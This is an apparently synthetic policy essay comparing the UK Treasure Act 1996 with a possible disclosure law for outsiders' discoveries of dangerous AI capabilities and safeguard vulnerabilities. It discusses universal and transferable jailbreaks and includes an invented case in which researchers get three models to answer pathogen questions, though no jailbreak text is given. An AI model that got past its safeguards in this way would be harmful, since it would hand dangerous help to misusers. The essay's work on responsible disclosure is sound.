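# Could a Treasure Act-style law govern outsiders' discoveries of dangerous AI capabilities and vulnerabilities?

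## What would a treasure law for AI discoveries be?

The UK's *Treasure Act 1996* governs what happens when someone in England, Wales or Northern Ireland finds old gold or silver, a hoard of coins, or certain other historical objects. Most finders are hobbyists. Metal detectorists make over 90% of treasure finds, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Treasure Act 1996* (2023) from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). In AI, too, independent searchers who don't work for the companies that build the most powerful models sometimes discover that a model can help someone cause serious harm, or that its safeguards don't work. Could a law modelled on the Treasure Act govern those discoveries?

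The Act has four main parts: a duty to report, a ruling, an acquisition and a reward. A finder who believes, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that an object is treasure must notify the coroner within 14 days. The coroner, a judicial officer who also holds inquests into deaths, rules on whether the object is legally treasure. Treasure normally belongs to the Crown as soon as someone finds it, and the Crown can transfer it to a museum that wants to acquire it. A government minister decides whether the museum must pay a reward, which can be as much as the find's full market value, and how the finder, the landowner and any occupier of the land should share it.

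DCMS's code of practice for the *Treasure Act 1996* (2023) gives the Act's primary aim as preserving important finds in museum collections for public benefit. For example, the South West Heritage Trust acquired the Chew Valley Hoard, 2,584 coins from the time of the Norman Conquest, for £4.3 million to display at the Museum of Somerset. The hoard was the most valuable find on record when the Museums Association published *How can systems for reporting finds cope with the boom* (2025). A law for AI discoveries would need a different aim, because making a dangerous discovery public could enable misuse. The law's purpose would be to get the discovery quickly to people who can do something about it, and to keep it from everyone else in the meantime.

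### What an outsider can learn about a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that trains it, its developer, feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data, and abilities emerge that nobody specified beforehand. Both the developer and outsiders learn what the model can do largely by trying it out.

Most people use these models over the internet, sending a request, usually in ordinary language, and reading the answer. They cannot inspect the model itself, and as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, they often cannot tell which version they are using. Once the developer has changed the model, an outsider may be unable to reproduce a problem they found. But an outsider can find a problem without breaking into anything, and may need only an account, some patience and knowledge of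 a specialist subject.

To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards.

Outsiders can notice things that a rich company's own testers have missed, partly because billions of people use general-purpose AI. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot identify every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in settings its makers never considered. Outsiders also bring independence from the company and expertise it may lack. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) count specialist firms under contract, independent security researchers and government testers among possible "finders". They also include the developers' own staff, but for a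 treasure law the finder is someone outside the company that built the model.

### Three kinds of discovery

An outsider may discover a dangerous capability that the developer has not reported. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could help cause grave harm. O'Brien and colleagues write about "dual-use" capabilities, some of which also have defensive uses. They take their definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. The order's examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought such definitions too vague, which is a reason for caution about writing one into a statute.

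Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent developer did not know about the capability or knew and preferred not to say. Ignorance is quite plausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released new models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out a capability is not the same as knowing it exists, and a microbiologist with a subscription might well learn something that the developer's own tests had left open.

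A vulnerability in a model's safeguards is a different sort of discovery. It is a weakness that lets someone make the model do what its makers meant to prevent. The most serious form is the universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's refusals across a whole class of forbidden requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models it examined. Both men work in AI safety research and have reported flaws to developers, so they have a stake in better treatment for people who do so, but that interest would not easily explain so large a count. Even a narrow jailbreak can have large consequences. According to the paper, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak that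 concerned cyberattacks.

Some flaws are also transferable, meaning they affect several developers' models. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Ruth Appel, who worked on the proposed framework, attributes this to similar training data or model architecture. Someone who finds a transferable flaw may therefore need to warn several companies.

Capabilities and vulnerabilities need to be treated together because how much each matters depends on the other. A jailbreak that unlocks only rude jokes is merely embarrassing, and a developer may be able to manage a dangerous capability if the safeguards around it hold. The public is at risk when a jailbreak gives access to a dangerous capability. The remedies differ, however. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. A capability is part of the model itself, so the developer may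 have to retrain the model, restrict who can use it or withdraw it.

An outsider can also use an AI model to find a flaw in somebody else's software, such as one that lets an attacker take over a web browser. In that case the flaw is in the browser, and the model is the equivalent of the metal detector. Software security has long had a procedure for such finds, usually called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix the flaw. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken in reports of vulnerabilities, brokered fixes among the affected companies and published advisories once the fixes were out.

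Software vulnerabilities are a useful comparison, but a treasure law for AI models would leave them to the system that already handles them. The boundary is not entirely clear, because a model's general ability to find such vulnerabilities is itself a dangerous capability. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a developer notices partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and reports it. US agencies then use the model to find and patch the weaknesses, a year before a hostile state has an equally capable model.

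A flaw in a model is also harder to pin down than a hole in a browser. Cattell and colleagues illustrate the point with a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to make mistakes, so a report that one junk email got through is worth very little, and even thousands of missed emails might call for no more than an update to the training data. A report that sets out an easy, repeatable way round the filter is another matter. Something similar holds for a frontier model, which may refuse a request on one occasion and grant it on the next. One alarming answer is weak evidence of a vulnerability, and the finder has to show a pattern. (Cattell and colleagues do allow for failures so bad that once is too often, and help with a weapon of mass destruction would be a fair candidate.)

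The existing vocabulary does not quite cover all this. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as their broadest term, for conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They use "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. A universal jailbreak fits both definitions of a flaw, but a dangerous capability may fit neither, because the developer may have set out to build a model that is brilliant at biology. "Discovery" is the better word for a law that covers both, and it does not imply that anyone has yet come to harm.

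### Who would play which part

No one appears to have proposed the Treasure Act as a model for AI. The closest proposals all start from cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues propose a coordinator, ideally inside the US government, to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to whoever can respond. Researchers described by Stanford HAI propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. Cattell and colleagues propose a panel to settle disputes over what counts as a flaw. None of these proposals would give the state ownership of what a finder reports.

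Lawyers have applied property law to flaws in code before. *Cyber Vulnerabilities as Trade Secrets*, a 2024 essay in the *Virginia Law Review Online*, finds nothing in the definition of a trade secret that excludes such flaws. On that view, a flaw can be a company's private property, whereas a treasure law would transfer it to public ownership.

The Act's cast of characters does have possible counterparts in AI, some more convincing than others.

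| Role under the Treasure Act | What the role involves | Possible AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Discovers the object, must report it, may receive a reward | An outside researcher or user who discovers a dangerous capability or a vulnerability | Close |
| Landowner | Owns the ground where the object lay; normally receives half of any reward | The developer of the model | Doubtful |
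| Coroner | Decides whether the object is treasure | A government testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or an independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose | Doubtful |
| Treasure Valuation Committee | Unpaid independent experts who advise the minister on the find's value and on the reward | A panel of experts who grade the severity of the discovery and recommend a payment | Fair on severity, doubtful on price |
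| Museum | Acquires the object, keeps it for the public and funds the reward | A clearinghouse or public body that holds the report, perhaps with money from developers | Doubtful |

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave have in mind would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and pay finders from a fund that developers pay into. The Treasure Act keeps these jobs separate. The Crown, which owns the treasure until a museum acquires it, has no obvious counterpart in AI.

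### An invented case

Suppose two researchers in England share an interest in AI safety. Neither works for an AI company, and nobody has hired them to test anything. On Monday they find a universal jailbreak for an American developer's well-known frontier model. By Friday they have found that it also works on models from two other American developers.

The jailbreak gets the models to answer questions about pathogens that they would ordinarily refuse, and the answers are detailed and confident. Neither researcher is a biologist, so they cannot tell whether the answers would actually help someone trying to start an outbreak. One of the developers has published test results indicating that its model gives novices no meaningful help of this kind. If the answers are sound, those results are wrong, and the researchers have found an unreported dangerous capability as well as a vulnerability.

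They have also broken the terms of use of all three models, which forbid users to seek this kind of content for any reason, and any of the companies could close the researchers' accounts. The researchers would like credit for the work and would accept money.

The researchers have a short piece of text and a folder of transcripts, and they have not told anyone yet. Anyone who obtained the text could use it to get the same help from three models until each company had fixed the vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues found that companies that receive such reports do not by default pass them on to others, so the researchers would have to warn all three themselves.

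## How does the Treasure Act handle a find?

Until 1997 the Crown could claim old gold and silver only under the common law of treasure trove, which dated back at least to the 12th century. A find qualified only if it was made largely of precious metal, someone had hidden it intending to come back for it, and neither the owner nor the owner's heirs were known. Intention was hard to establish because the person who had left the find had usually been dead for centuries.

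Chris Bevan, in *A New Definition of 'Treasure' under the Treasure Act 1996* (2023), gives the Sutton Hoo ship burial as an example of how arbitrary the results could be. Archaeologists uncovered this Anglo-Saxon grave in Suffolk in 1939, but it did not count as treasure trove because mourners do not bury grave goods intending to recover them. Judges had to improvise, and in a 1903 case involving the British Museum, one was ready to presume that the original owner had hidden the objects, which left the finder to prove otherwise.

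In the early 20th century, decades before the Act, the Treasury began paying people who declared treasure. According to DCMS's *Revising the definition of treasure in the Treasure Act 1996* (2020), the government's response to a public consultation, the aim was to avoid a repeat of the Cheapside Hoard affair of 1912. No coroner held an inquest into that hoard, and it stayed together only through the efforts of the dealer who had bought it from the finders.

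The Treasure Act 1996 replaced most of this with things that an expert can measure. Under section 1, treasure means:

- any object other than a coin that is at least 300 years old and at least 10% gold or silver by weight;
- coins at least 300 years old, if the find includes two or more with that much gold or silver, or ten or more of any metal;
- objects at least 200 years old that belong to a class the minister has designated as outstandingly important;
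- anything that would have been treasure trove under the old law, whatever its age;
- anything else that was part of the same find.

A clay pot holding a hoard of silver coins is treasure too. The old test of whether the owner hid the object intending to recover it still applies to cases such as a cache of Victorian sovereigns in a wall. Natural objects, such as fossils, are not treasure, and neither is wreck from the sea, which has its own law. The government first used its power to designate new classes of treasure in 2002, adding prehistoric objects containing any gold or silver and groups of two or more prehistoric objects made of other metals.

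The Act's definition of treasure applies at the moment an object is found. A single gold coin is not normally treasure. If the detectorist who found it later finds more coins from the same hoard, those are treasure, but the first coin still isn't. This rule would be harder to apply to discoveries about AI models, because a jailbreak that unlocks nothing dangerous when someone finds it could become serious when the developer releases a more capable model with the same weakness.

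### The significance test

Two Roman helmets show the trouble with defining treasure by its metal. The Hallaton Helmet, found in fragments in Leicestershire in 2000, qualified as treasure because it had a thin covering of silver sheet and flecks of gold leaf. The Crosby Garrett Helmet, which a metal detectorist found in 2010, did not qualify because it was made of copper alloy. A private bidder bought it at auction for £2.3 million, and Bevan counts it as lost to the public.

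DCMS asked the public in 2019 how to close the gap. One option was to define anything above a certain value as treasure, which Pocketmags' *Plan to redefine treasure law* put at £10,000. Another was to list more types of object. According to its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Treasure (Designation) (Amendment) Order 2023* (2023), DCMS rejected both because an object's historical importance does not necessarily follow its price, and even a long list would probably miss some important finds. Many respondents preferred a test of significance, which British law already used for listed buildings and export controls.

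*The Treasure (Designation) (Amendment) Order 2023* (2023) created that test for objects found on or after 30 July 2023. An object qualifies if it is at least 200 years old, any part of it is metal, and it gives an "exceptional insight" into the history, archaeology or culture of the nation or one of its regions. The insight must come from one or more of three factors:

- the object's rarity as an example of its type found in the UK;
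- the place, region or part of the UK where the finder found it;
- its connection with a particular person or event.

Objects that do not qualify as treasure individually can qualify together if they belong to the same find. Under DCMS's code of practice, which Parliament approved alongside the change, a rare object is not treasure if historians can learn little from it. A link with a famous person needs strong positive evidence.

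The government intended the threshold for the new class to be high. The National Council for Metal Detecting (2023) reported repeated assurances from DCMS that the class would add fewer than 100 cases a year, and told its members that nothing would change for about 95% of treasure items.

Bevan welcomes the new class but thinks it has made the law less clear. Until 2023, deciding whether something was treasure was complicated but mostly mechanical. Now a detectorist has to judge whether a find offers exceptional historical insight, and so does a local coroner, who may know little archaeology. Some detectorists might think the change means they must report everything, while others might take it as permission to decide for themselves and throw away something important. Bevan was writing within months of the change, so these are predictions, but they are plausible.

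An AI law would face this difficulty from the start, because a dangerous capability can't be measured the way the gold in an object can. Legislators could list capabilities, with the same risk of gaps that DCMS saw in listing objects, or they could write a general test of seriousness and leave somebody to apply it. The Treasure Act operated for almost 26 years before it had such a test, and the great majority of cases still don't depend on it.

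### The finder's duty

Section 8 of the Act requires finders to report an object if they have "reasonable grounds" for thinking it is treasure, even if they don't think so or would rather not know. According to DCMS's code, a finder may have reasonable grounds if the object is of higher quality than their usual finds, if it resembles something a coroner has already declared treasure, or if a curator or dealer has told them it is important. A finder who is unsure should report the object. Finders in Northern Ireland have less to decide, because they must report all archaeological finds to the national museum.

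The 14 days begin on the day after the find or, if later, on the day when the finder first believes or has reason to believe that the object is treasure. Someone who has kept a brooch for ten years and then sees a matching one in a museum has 14 days from then.

This rule would give the two researchers in the invented case two separate reporting periods. They found their universal jailbreak on a Monday, and if they understood what it was, the time for reporting it would run from Tuesday. They could not tell whether the model's answers about pathogens were any good, so the time for reporting a dangerous capability might not start until a biologist looked at the transcripts. A rule that treated alarming answers as reasonable grounds in themselves would start both periods at the same time, but it would also produce more false alarms.

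A finder who fails to report commits a criminal offence. The maximum penalty is three months in prison, a fine, or both. The government's online guidance, *Report treasure*, describes the fine as unlimited. An amendment to the *Treasure Act 1996 (c. 24)* would raise the maximum prison term to 51 weeks, but section 8 still sets it at three months. The finder may also lose some or all of any reward.

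A finder who fails to report on time has a defence if they can prove that they had a reasonable excuse and that it has lasted. A hospital stay would presumably excuse a late report, but not a further year's delay after the finder came home.

The duty does not currently extend to people who acquire the object later, such as a dealer who buys an unreported hoard. Section 30 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 would add a section 8A to the Treasure Act, which would also give them 14 days to notify the coroner if they believed, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the object was treasure and that nobody had reported it. Neither provision is in force, according to legislation.gov.uk, the official database of UK law. Its text of the Treasure Act includes all changes known to be in force by 12 July 2026.

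Section 8A depends on an office that the government has not set up. In England and Wales, reports under it would go to a single Coroner for Treasure, who would investigate every suspected treasure find, according to the official notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*. In its 2020 response, DCMS said it planned to bring the treasure sections into force as a long-term aim, but that this would first need another Act of Parliament.

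DCMS's code nevertheless says that later holders "must" report, but the Act has no offence in force that punishes them for failing to do so. The code also warns that anyone who keeps unreported treasure may be committing an offence under the Theft Act 1968, which may be the more serious threat to a dishonest dealer.

The gap would matter more for AI because a jailbreak, unlike a hoard, can be copied. The researchers could send theirs to fifty people in a minute, and a duty that bound only the original finder would not apply to any of them.

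### From the ground to the museum

In 2023 members of the public found a pot of 1,368 coins during construction work in Worcestershire. Someone had buried it around AD 55, during the Roman conquest of Britain. Museums Worcestershire calls the find, known as the Conquest Hoard, the largest from Nero's reign ever found in Britain, according to Ancient Herald's *Worcestershire Conquest Hoard of Nero coins bought by museum* (2026). With so many silver coins of that age, the hoard easily met the ordinary definition of treasure, so nobody had to argue that it was significant.

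A find like this goes through the following steps if a museum wants it.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report the find | Finder | 14 days |
| Write an expert report | Local archaeologist or museum curator | 90 days |
| Express an interest | Museums | 28 days |
| Hold an inquest | Coroner | 90 days from receiving the report |
| Value the find and recommend a reward | Treasure Valuation Committee | Next appropriate meeting |
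| Raise the money | Museum acquiring the find | 90 days, or 120 if it applies for outside funding |

The Act itself sets only the 14-day limit. The other figures are targets in DCMS's code, and coroners and curators do not face prison for missing them. If each step took its full time and none overlapped, the process would take a little over ten months, plus the time for valuation. DCMS generally expects a case in which a museum acquires the find to take 12 to 18 months.

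Although section 8 requires the finder to notify the coroner, in England the finder normally goes to a Finds Liaison Officer. These are archaeologists who work around the country for the Portable Antiquities Scheme, which records objects that members of the public find. The finders of the Conquest Hoard reported it through the scheme. The officer passes the details to the coroner, and the code treats the finder's duty as done. (Another provision that is not yet in force, section 8B, would put this arrangement into the Act.)

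The finder has to say where the object was to within a 10-metre square, how deep it lay and what else was nearby, and should not try to clean it. They must also hand it over "as soon as is practicable", a looser deadline than the one for reporting it. Until then, the finder is looking after somebody else's property and has a legal duty to take care of it. This works tolerably well for a pot of coins, which the finder no longer has after depositing it, but the researchers could hand over their jailbreak and still have a perfect copy.

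The expert report covers who found the object, where and when they found it, what it is and whether it meets the definition of treasure. The 90 days start when the officer has both the object and all the paperwork. Finds that need excavating in a laboratory or depend on the significance test can take longer.

Museums then have 28 days to say whether they are interested in the find. DCMS proposed this limit in the 2019 consultation, and 747 of the 805 people and organisations who answered the question agreed that it would speed up the process. Expressing interest does not commit a museum to anything, though the museum should first get a rough idea of what the find is worth. If several museums want the same find, the local one normally has preference.

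The coroner is supposed to wait for the museums' answer before holding an inquest. If none is interested, there is usually no inquest. The minister can disclaim the Crown's title, and the object normally goes back to the finder unless the landowner objects within 28 days. So many objects that may well be treasure never receive a ruling, because no museum wants them. This is a sensible way to save work on objects like worn silver buckles. It would be a poor way to sort reports about AI, because a discovery could be very dangerous even if no institution had the money or the wish to take it on.

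An inquest, when there is one, is meant to establish whether the find is treasure, who found it, and when and where, according to *Treasure: A Practical Guide for Coroners* (2015) by Peter Thornton, then Chief Coroner. There is rarely a jury. If none of the interested parties plans to attend and the coroner does not need to hear from the expert, the coroner should decide the case from the documents alone. A finder who disagrees with the decision can ask a court to review it.

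Thornton also tells coroners not to announce the landowner's name and address or a precise grid reference in open court, because publicity about the location could lead to damage to the land and whatever else is buried there. The object itself is not secret, and museums may publicise it to raise money. A treasure process for AI would need to reverse this. A jailbreak itself would have to be kept secret, but the public could safely learn who found it and which companies it affected, at least after a while.

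The coroner declared the Conquest Hoard to be treasure in June 2024, which was reasonably quick. Bevan cites cases in which coroners took up to two years to decide, and says many were unfamiliar with the rules.

After that, the Treasure Valuation Committee obtains an independent valuation, invites comments from the museum, the finder and the landowner, and makes a recommendation to the minister. Once the minister has decided, the museum has to raise the money. Museums Worcestershire needed a two-year appeal and had acquired the hoard by December 2026, about three years after the find, perhaps more. The code lets a museum that misses the deadline carry on if it can show that it is still interested and has a realistic plan for raising the money. The Crown's title passes to the museum when the museum pays.

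The coins had been in the ground for nearly 2,000 years, so three more years in storage did them no harm. For the two researchers, even the first 14 days would be a long time, because somebody else might find the same jailbreak within them.

### Who owns the find, and who gets paid

Under section 4 of the Treasure Act, treasure belongs to the Crown from the moment it is found, before the coroner or anyone else has looked at it. The inquest establishes whether the object is treasure. People often describe the Act as giving museums a right of first refusal; Pocketmags, for example, describes treasure as "offered to a museum for first refusal". That term normally means that an owner who wants to sell must offer the thing to one particular buyer before anyone else, but a finder of treasure doesn't own it and so has nothing to sell.

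The Crown transfers treasure to a museum, and the museum pays a reward. In its 2020 response, DCMS corrected members of the public who thought that finders sell treasure to museums. Ancient Herald makes the same mistake when it reports that Museums Worcestershire "has bought" the hoard. The finder cannot hold out for a better price or offer the coins to a collector instead. The museum has no right to the object either, because under section 6 the minister decides where it goes.

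The 2023 Order exempted finds on certain Church of England land from the Act because the Church has its own legal system for looking after them. In return, the Church agreed to give museums first refusal if it ever sells an object that would otherwise have been treasure.

Treasure belongs to the Crown, or in some places to another body such as the Duchy of Cornwall or the City of London, but the rights of the original owner and their heirs come first if anyone can identify them. Nobody can identify the heirs to a Roman hoard, so the Crown takes something that no living person can show they have lost. An AI model, however, has a known developer. Owning the model is not the same as owning the knowledge of what is wrong with it, but the developer would have a much stronger objection to the state claiming that knowledge than the original owner's descendants have to the Crown claiming a Roman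 hoard.

Section 10 leaves nearly every decision about the reward to the minister. The reward cannot exceed the find's market value, which the minister also determines. The minister can reward people other than the finder, the landowner and the occupier, such as anyone else involved in the find.

DCMS's code, not the Act, sets out the usual split of the reward. The committee normally recommends 50% for the landowner, with the finders sharing the rest. It considers any private agreement between them but does not have to follow it. Archaeologists who find treasure on a planned dig get no reward, but the landowner can still receive the usual half.

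Under section 10, a finder cannot sue the museum or the minister for payment of a reward, but can ask a court to review whether the minister made the decision lawfully. The finder must report the find or risk prison, and in return becomes eligible for a reward that the minister may decide not to give.

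## Did the Treasure Act make finders report?

Finders now report about sixty times as many treasure finds a year as they did before the Act came into force in September 1997. Roger Bland's *One Country's Response to the Problem of Looting* (2015) puts the earlier figure at about 25 a year. Bland formerly headed the British Museum department responsible for treasure, so he is judging a system he helped to run. By 2013 the figure was 994. DCMS's *Reported Treasure Finds 2023 and 2024 Statistical Release* (2025) gives 1,343 for 2023 and 1,540 for 2024, the most since records began. The 2024 figure is provisional, and DCMS scheduled the final one for November 2026, in its *Statistical release for Reported Treasure Finds (2024 and 2025)*. The 2023 figure changed little when it was revised, from 1,358 to 1,343.

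A sixtyfold rise overstates the change, because the two figures count different things. The 25 were finds that qualified as treasure trove and that museums had the chance to acquire. The 1,540 include every reported find that might turn out to be treasure. A fairer comparison is with the 378 finds from 2023 that museums acquired, received as gifts or were still trying to acquire, which is about 15 times the old total.

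These were the outcomes for all the finds reported in 2023, as they stood in November 2025:

| Outcome | Finds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A museum acquired the find or still hoped to | 328 | 24% |
| The finder, the landowner or both gave up their reward so that a museum could have it | 50 | 4% |
| The Crown disclaimed the find | 728 | 54% |
| The find was not treasure | 68 | 5% |
| Undecided | 169 | 13% |

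Over half the finds were disclaimed, so the finder or landowner got no reward but could normally sell the object openly. So for most people, obeying the law takes some time and paperwork. Few reported finds turned out not to be treasure, though DCMS counts disclaimed finds as treasure, and many of those never had an inquest.

### Why reports rose

The new definition explains much of the increase. Under the old test of deliberate hiding, most treasure trove cases had been coin hoards. The Act added single objects, such as a gold ring that its medieval owner had lost, which finders did not have to report under the law of treasure trove. In 2023, 81% of reported finds were objects other than coins.

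By November 2025, DCMS had recorded only two finds under the 2023 extension to objects of exceptional significance: a 9th-century penny of Aethelstan II and a Roman lamp shaped like a sandalled foot.

Bland looked at coin hoards alone to see whether finders had also become more willing to report. Archaeologists logged an average of 26 a year in the decade before the Act and 67 a year after it. The earlier figure already included bronze hoards and small groups of coins that were not treasure trove, so changing the definition of treasure should have made little difference. This is good evidence that something changed finders' behaviour, but an average over so many years cannot show whether reports jumped in 1997 or climbed gradually as more people took up metal detecting.

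Nobody seems to know how fast metal detecting has grown. Bland (2013), in *Response*, put the number of detectorists in England and Wales at 9,000 to 10,000. A government survey for 2024/25 found that about 1% of adults in England had gone metal detecting at least once in the past year. That would be several hundred thousand people, many of whom may have gone only once. The two figures are not comparable, so they don't show whether the typical detectorist reports more than before.

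But more searching does not always lead to more reports. Bland and Xavier Loriot collected all the finds of Roman gold coins in Britain that they could trace, including coins that had appeared only in sales catalogues, websites and hobby magazines. New finds rose from 2.4 a year to 6 a year after metal detecting began in the 1970s. They stayed flat in France and Germany, although France, by one estimate, also had about 10,000 detectorists. French law forbids them to search for archaeological objects without permission from the state, which does not enforce the ban and has no system for recording what they find. The British increase covers decades both before and after the Act took effect in 1997, so it is better evidence for tolerating the hobby than for the Act's duty to report.

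### The Portable Antiquities Scheme

The Portable Antiquities Scheme started alongside the Act, so their effects are very hard to separate. Before then, relations between archaeologists and detectorists had been poor. When cheap detectors arrived in the 1970s, some archaeologists campaigned for controls under the slogan "Stop Taking Our Past". The campaign won little political support and caused a good deal of distrust among detectorists. Archaeologists in Norfolk and Suffolk tried working with detectorists instead, and the scheme later took the same approach across England and Wales.

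The scheme has about 40 Finds Liaison Officers, some of them part-time. They identify and record finds that the law does not require anyone to report, then return them. The officers recorded 79,616 finds in 2024, up from 53,490 in 2022, according to the Museums Association's *PAS report highlights public engagement in museums* (2026). The 2024 total is about fifty finds for every treasure case. Fear of prosecution cannot explain why people bring in these objects.

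Norfolk, where the cooperation began, had the most recorded finds and the most treasure cases of any county in 2024. This fits the idea that good relations encourage reporting, but Norfolk also has a lot of ploughed land, where detecting is easiest. The scheme may well have helped the Act work by providing someone local who could tell finders whether the Act's duty to report or its possible reward applied to them.

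The number of recorded finds also depends on how many the officers can process. The Museums Association describes 2024 as the third record year in a row, but Bland reports that the scheme added 97,509 finds to its database in 2011. Even then, staff could not record everything people brought them. A fall in the figures could therefore reflect fewer staff, even if finders were just as willing to report.

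### How much goes unreported?

Counts of reported finds don't measure what people leave unreported. Samuel Hardy, who studies the illegal antiquities trade, tried to estimate the losses in *Quantitative analysis of open-source data on metal detecting for cultural property* (2017). He covered a range of countries, including some that allow metal detecting freely and others that restrict or ban it.

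He began with online forums and social networks for detectorists, and used a poll of 668 members to estimate how many people were active in each place. To estimate how long they spent searching, he used the habits of 101 detectorists, the worst weather 151 would go out in, and the seasonal pattern of more than a million finds in the Portable Antiquities Scheme's records. He arrived at a minimum average of 286 hours per person per year. He then used the number of people and their hours to estimate how many objects they dug up.

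Hardy concluded that permissive rules fail to limit the loss of archaeological evidence. Legalising detecting might reduce illegal trade, but more people would dig things up without recording them. For England and Wales, his original paper suggested that law-abiding detectorists failed to report perhaps 2,079,394 recordable objects a year, or 96.13% of the total. This figure is surprisingly precise for an estimate based on forum posts, and Hardy later published corrections to the paper. It also doesn't measure lawbreaking, because "recordable" objects include any find of interest to the scheme, and most of them are not treasure.

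Raimund Karl's *Another response to papers by Samuel A. Hardy* (2019) rejects both Hardy's method and his conclusion. Karl's most damaging point is that Hardy estimated the minimum number of detectorists for ten countries, most of them with restrictive rules, but the actual number for the two with liberal rules, England and Wales (counted as one) and the United States. This was likely to make the liberal countries look worse whether or not they were.

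Karl also objects that Hardy never measured how often people report finds in countries with strict laws. Even if 96% of recordable objects in England and Wales go unreported, the proportion might be higher where reporting a find would mean confessing to illegal digging. Hardy's design could show that strict laws reduce digging, but not that liberal laws increase reporting.

Karl had a rival result to defend, from a 2018 paper with Katharina Möller. *An empirical examination of metal detecting* tested whether strict laws deter people from taking up the hobby. It found that about three times as many people per head belonged to detecting forums in Germany, which has stricter rules, as in Britain. Forum membership is a better measure of interest than of digging, and people who can't easily join a club may be more likely to go online. The result still counts against the assumption that a ban makes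 detectorists disappear.

Deckers, Dobat and colleagues (2018), in *The Complexities of Metal Detecting Policy and Practice*, also dispute Hardy's basic assumptions, though one of these archaeologists works for the Portable Antiquities Scheme. Banning (2019), in *The Archaeological Impacts of Metal Detecting*, uses Canada's many jurisdictions to argue that classing countries as permissive or restrictive is too crude. Hardy later developed his methods in *Metal-Detecting for Cultural Objects until ‘There Is Nothing Left’*, including a way to estimate the number of detectorists from the number of detectors on the market.

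Karl's criticisms weaken the comparison between countries more than they weaken the suspicion that many finds go unreported in England and Wales. Bland gives a much more encouraging figure for Roman gold coins, saying that the Portable Antiquities Scheme was recording 70% of current finds. He could count only coins that had surfaced somewhere, so the true share must be lower if some finders told nobody. Gold coins are also easier to recognise and more exciting to show people than buckle fragments.

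Neither the 4% implied by Hardy's estimate nor Bland's 70% is a compliance rate for the Treasure Act. Calculating one would require knowing how much treasure people find but don't report.

### Illegal detecting

The police don't know either. *Detecting Heritage Crime(s)*, by Adam Daubney, a Finds Liaison Officer, and Louise Nicholas, a criminologist, compared three sources of information on illegal metal detecting. It found 276 incidents from 2010 to 2017 on a list kept by Historic England, the public body that looks after England's historic environment. These were reports of suspected crimes, not convictions. The annual number roughly doubled over the period, but the police were also paying more attention.

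Daubney and Nicholas also asked all 49 UK police forces for their records from 2015 to 2017. Of the 39 that replied in time, 18 refused because the search would have taken too long. Police have no separate code for illegal metal detecting, so an officer might record it as theft, trespass or criminal damage. The forces that did search identified about 44 relevant cases, 29 of them in Lincolnshire, Norfolk and Suffolk. West Midlands Police found none, although Historic England's list had 18 for that region.

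A survey of liaison officers gave a better idea of how often treasure was involved. The officers helped law enforcement with 19 cases in 2015, 27 in 2016 and 31 in 2017. Much of the apparent increase may be due to more responses to the survey, which had 15 for the first year and 30 for the second. Possible treasure that nobody had reported to the coroner was the second most common subject, after illegal detecting.

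Some of that treasure ends up on the open market. In 2006 eBay agreed with the Portable Antiquities Scheme to remove suspicious listings when the scheme and the police notified it. By 2015 the scheme had followed up several hundred cases of possible treasure on the site. Some sellers agreed to report their finds, but the monitoring had not led to any prosecutions.

The law has also made evasion easier. Some finders claim they dug up an object before the Act took effect in September 1997. Prosecutors had only six months to bring a case for failing to report, and Bland says some cases ran out of time before the coroner had decided whether the object was treasure. In 2009 Parliament passed amendments to tackle both problems, but the government had not brought them into force when he wrote.

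### The Herefordshire hoard

In June 2015 two metal detectorists, George Powell and Layton Davies, found a Viking hoard at Eye, near Leominster in Herefordshire. The hoard, buried in the late 9th century, contained a gold ring, a gold bracelet, a silver ingot, a rock-crystal pendant mounted in gold and an estimated 300 coins. One coin showed Alfred the Great of Wessex with Ceolwulf II of Mercia, possible evidence of an alliance between their kingdoms that historians had not known about.

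Powell and Davies were metal detecting illegally on Lord Cawley's land. They showed only a few pieces of the hoard to the local liaison officer, Peter Reavill, and sold much of the rest through dealers in Cardiff and London. Police later recovered photographs that Davies had deleted from his phone, which showed that the hoard was far larger than the men had admitted.

In 2019 a court convicted both men of theft and of concealing the find. The judge sentenced Powell to ten years in prison and Davies to eight and a half. The court also convicted two coin dealers, Simon Wicks and Paul Wells, of concealment. Wicks received five years. Wells fell ill during the hearing, which delayed his sentencing.

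The authorities recovered the jewellery, the ingot and 31 coins. About 270 coins were still missing in December 2022, when Worcester Crown Court heard that they were worth an estimated £2.4 million. The court ordered Powell and Davies to repay more than £600,000 each or face another five years in prison. In January 2025 magistrates in Birmingham issued a warrant for Powell's arrest after he failed to appear.

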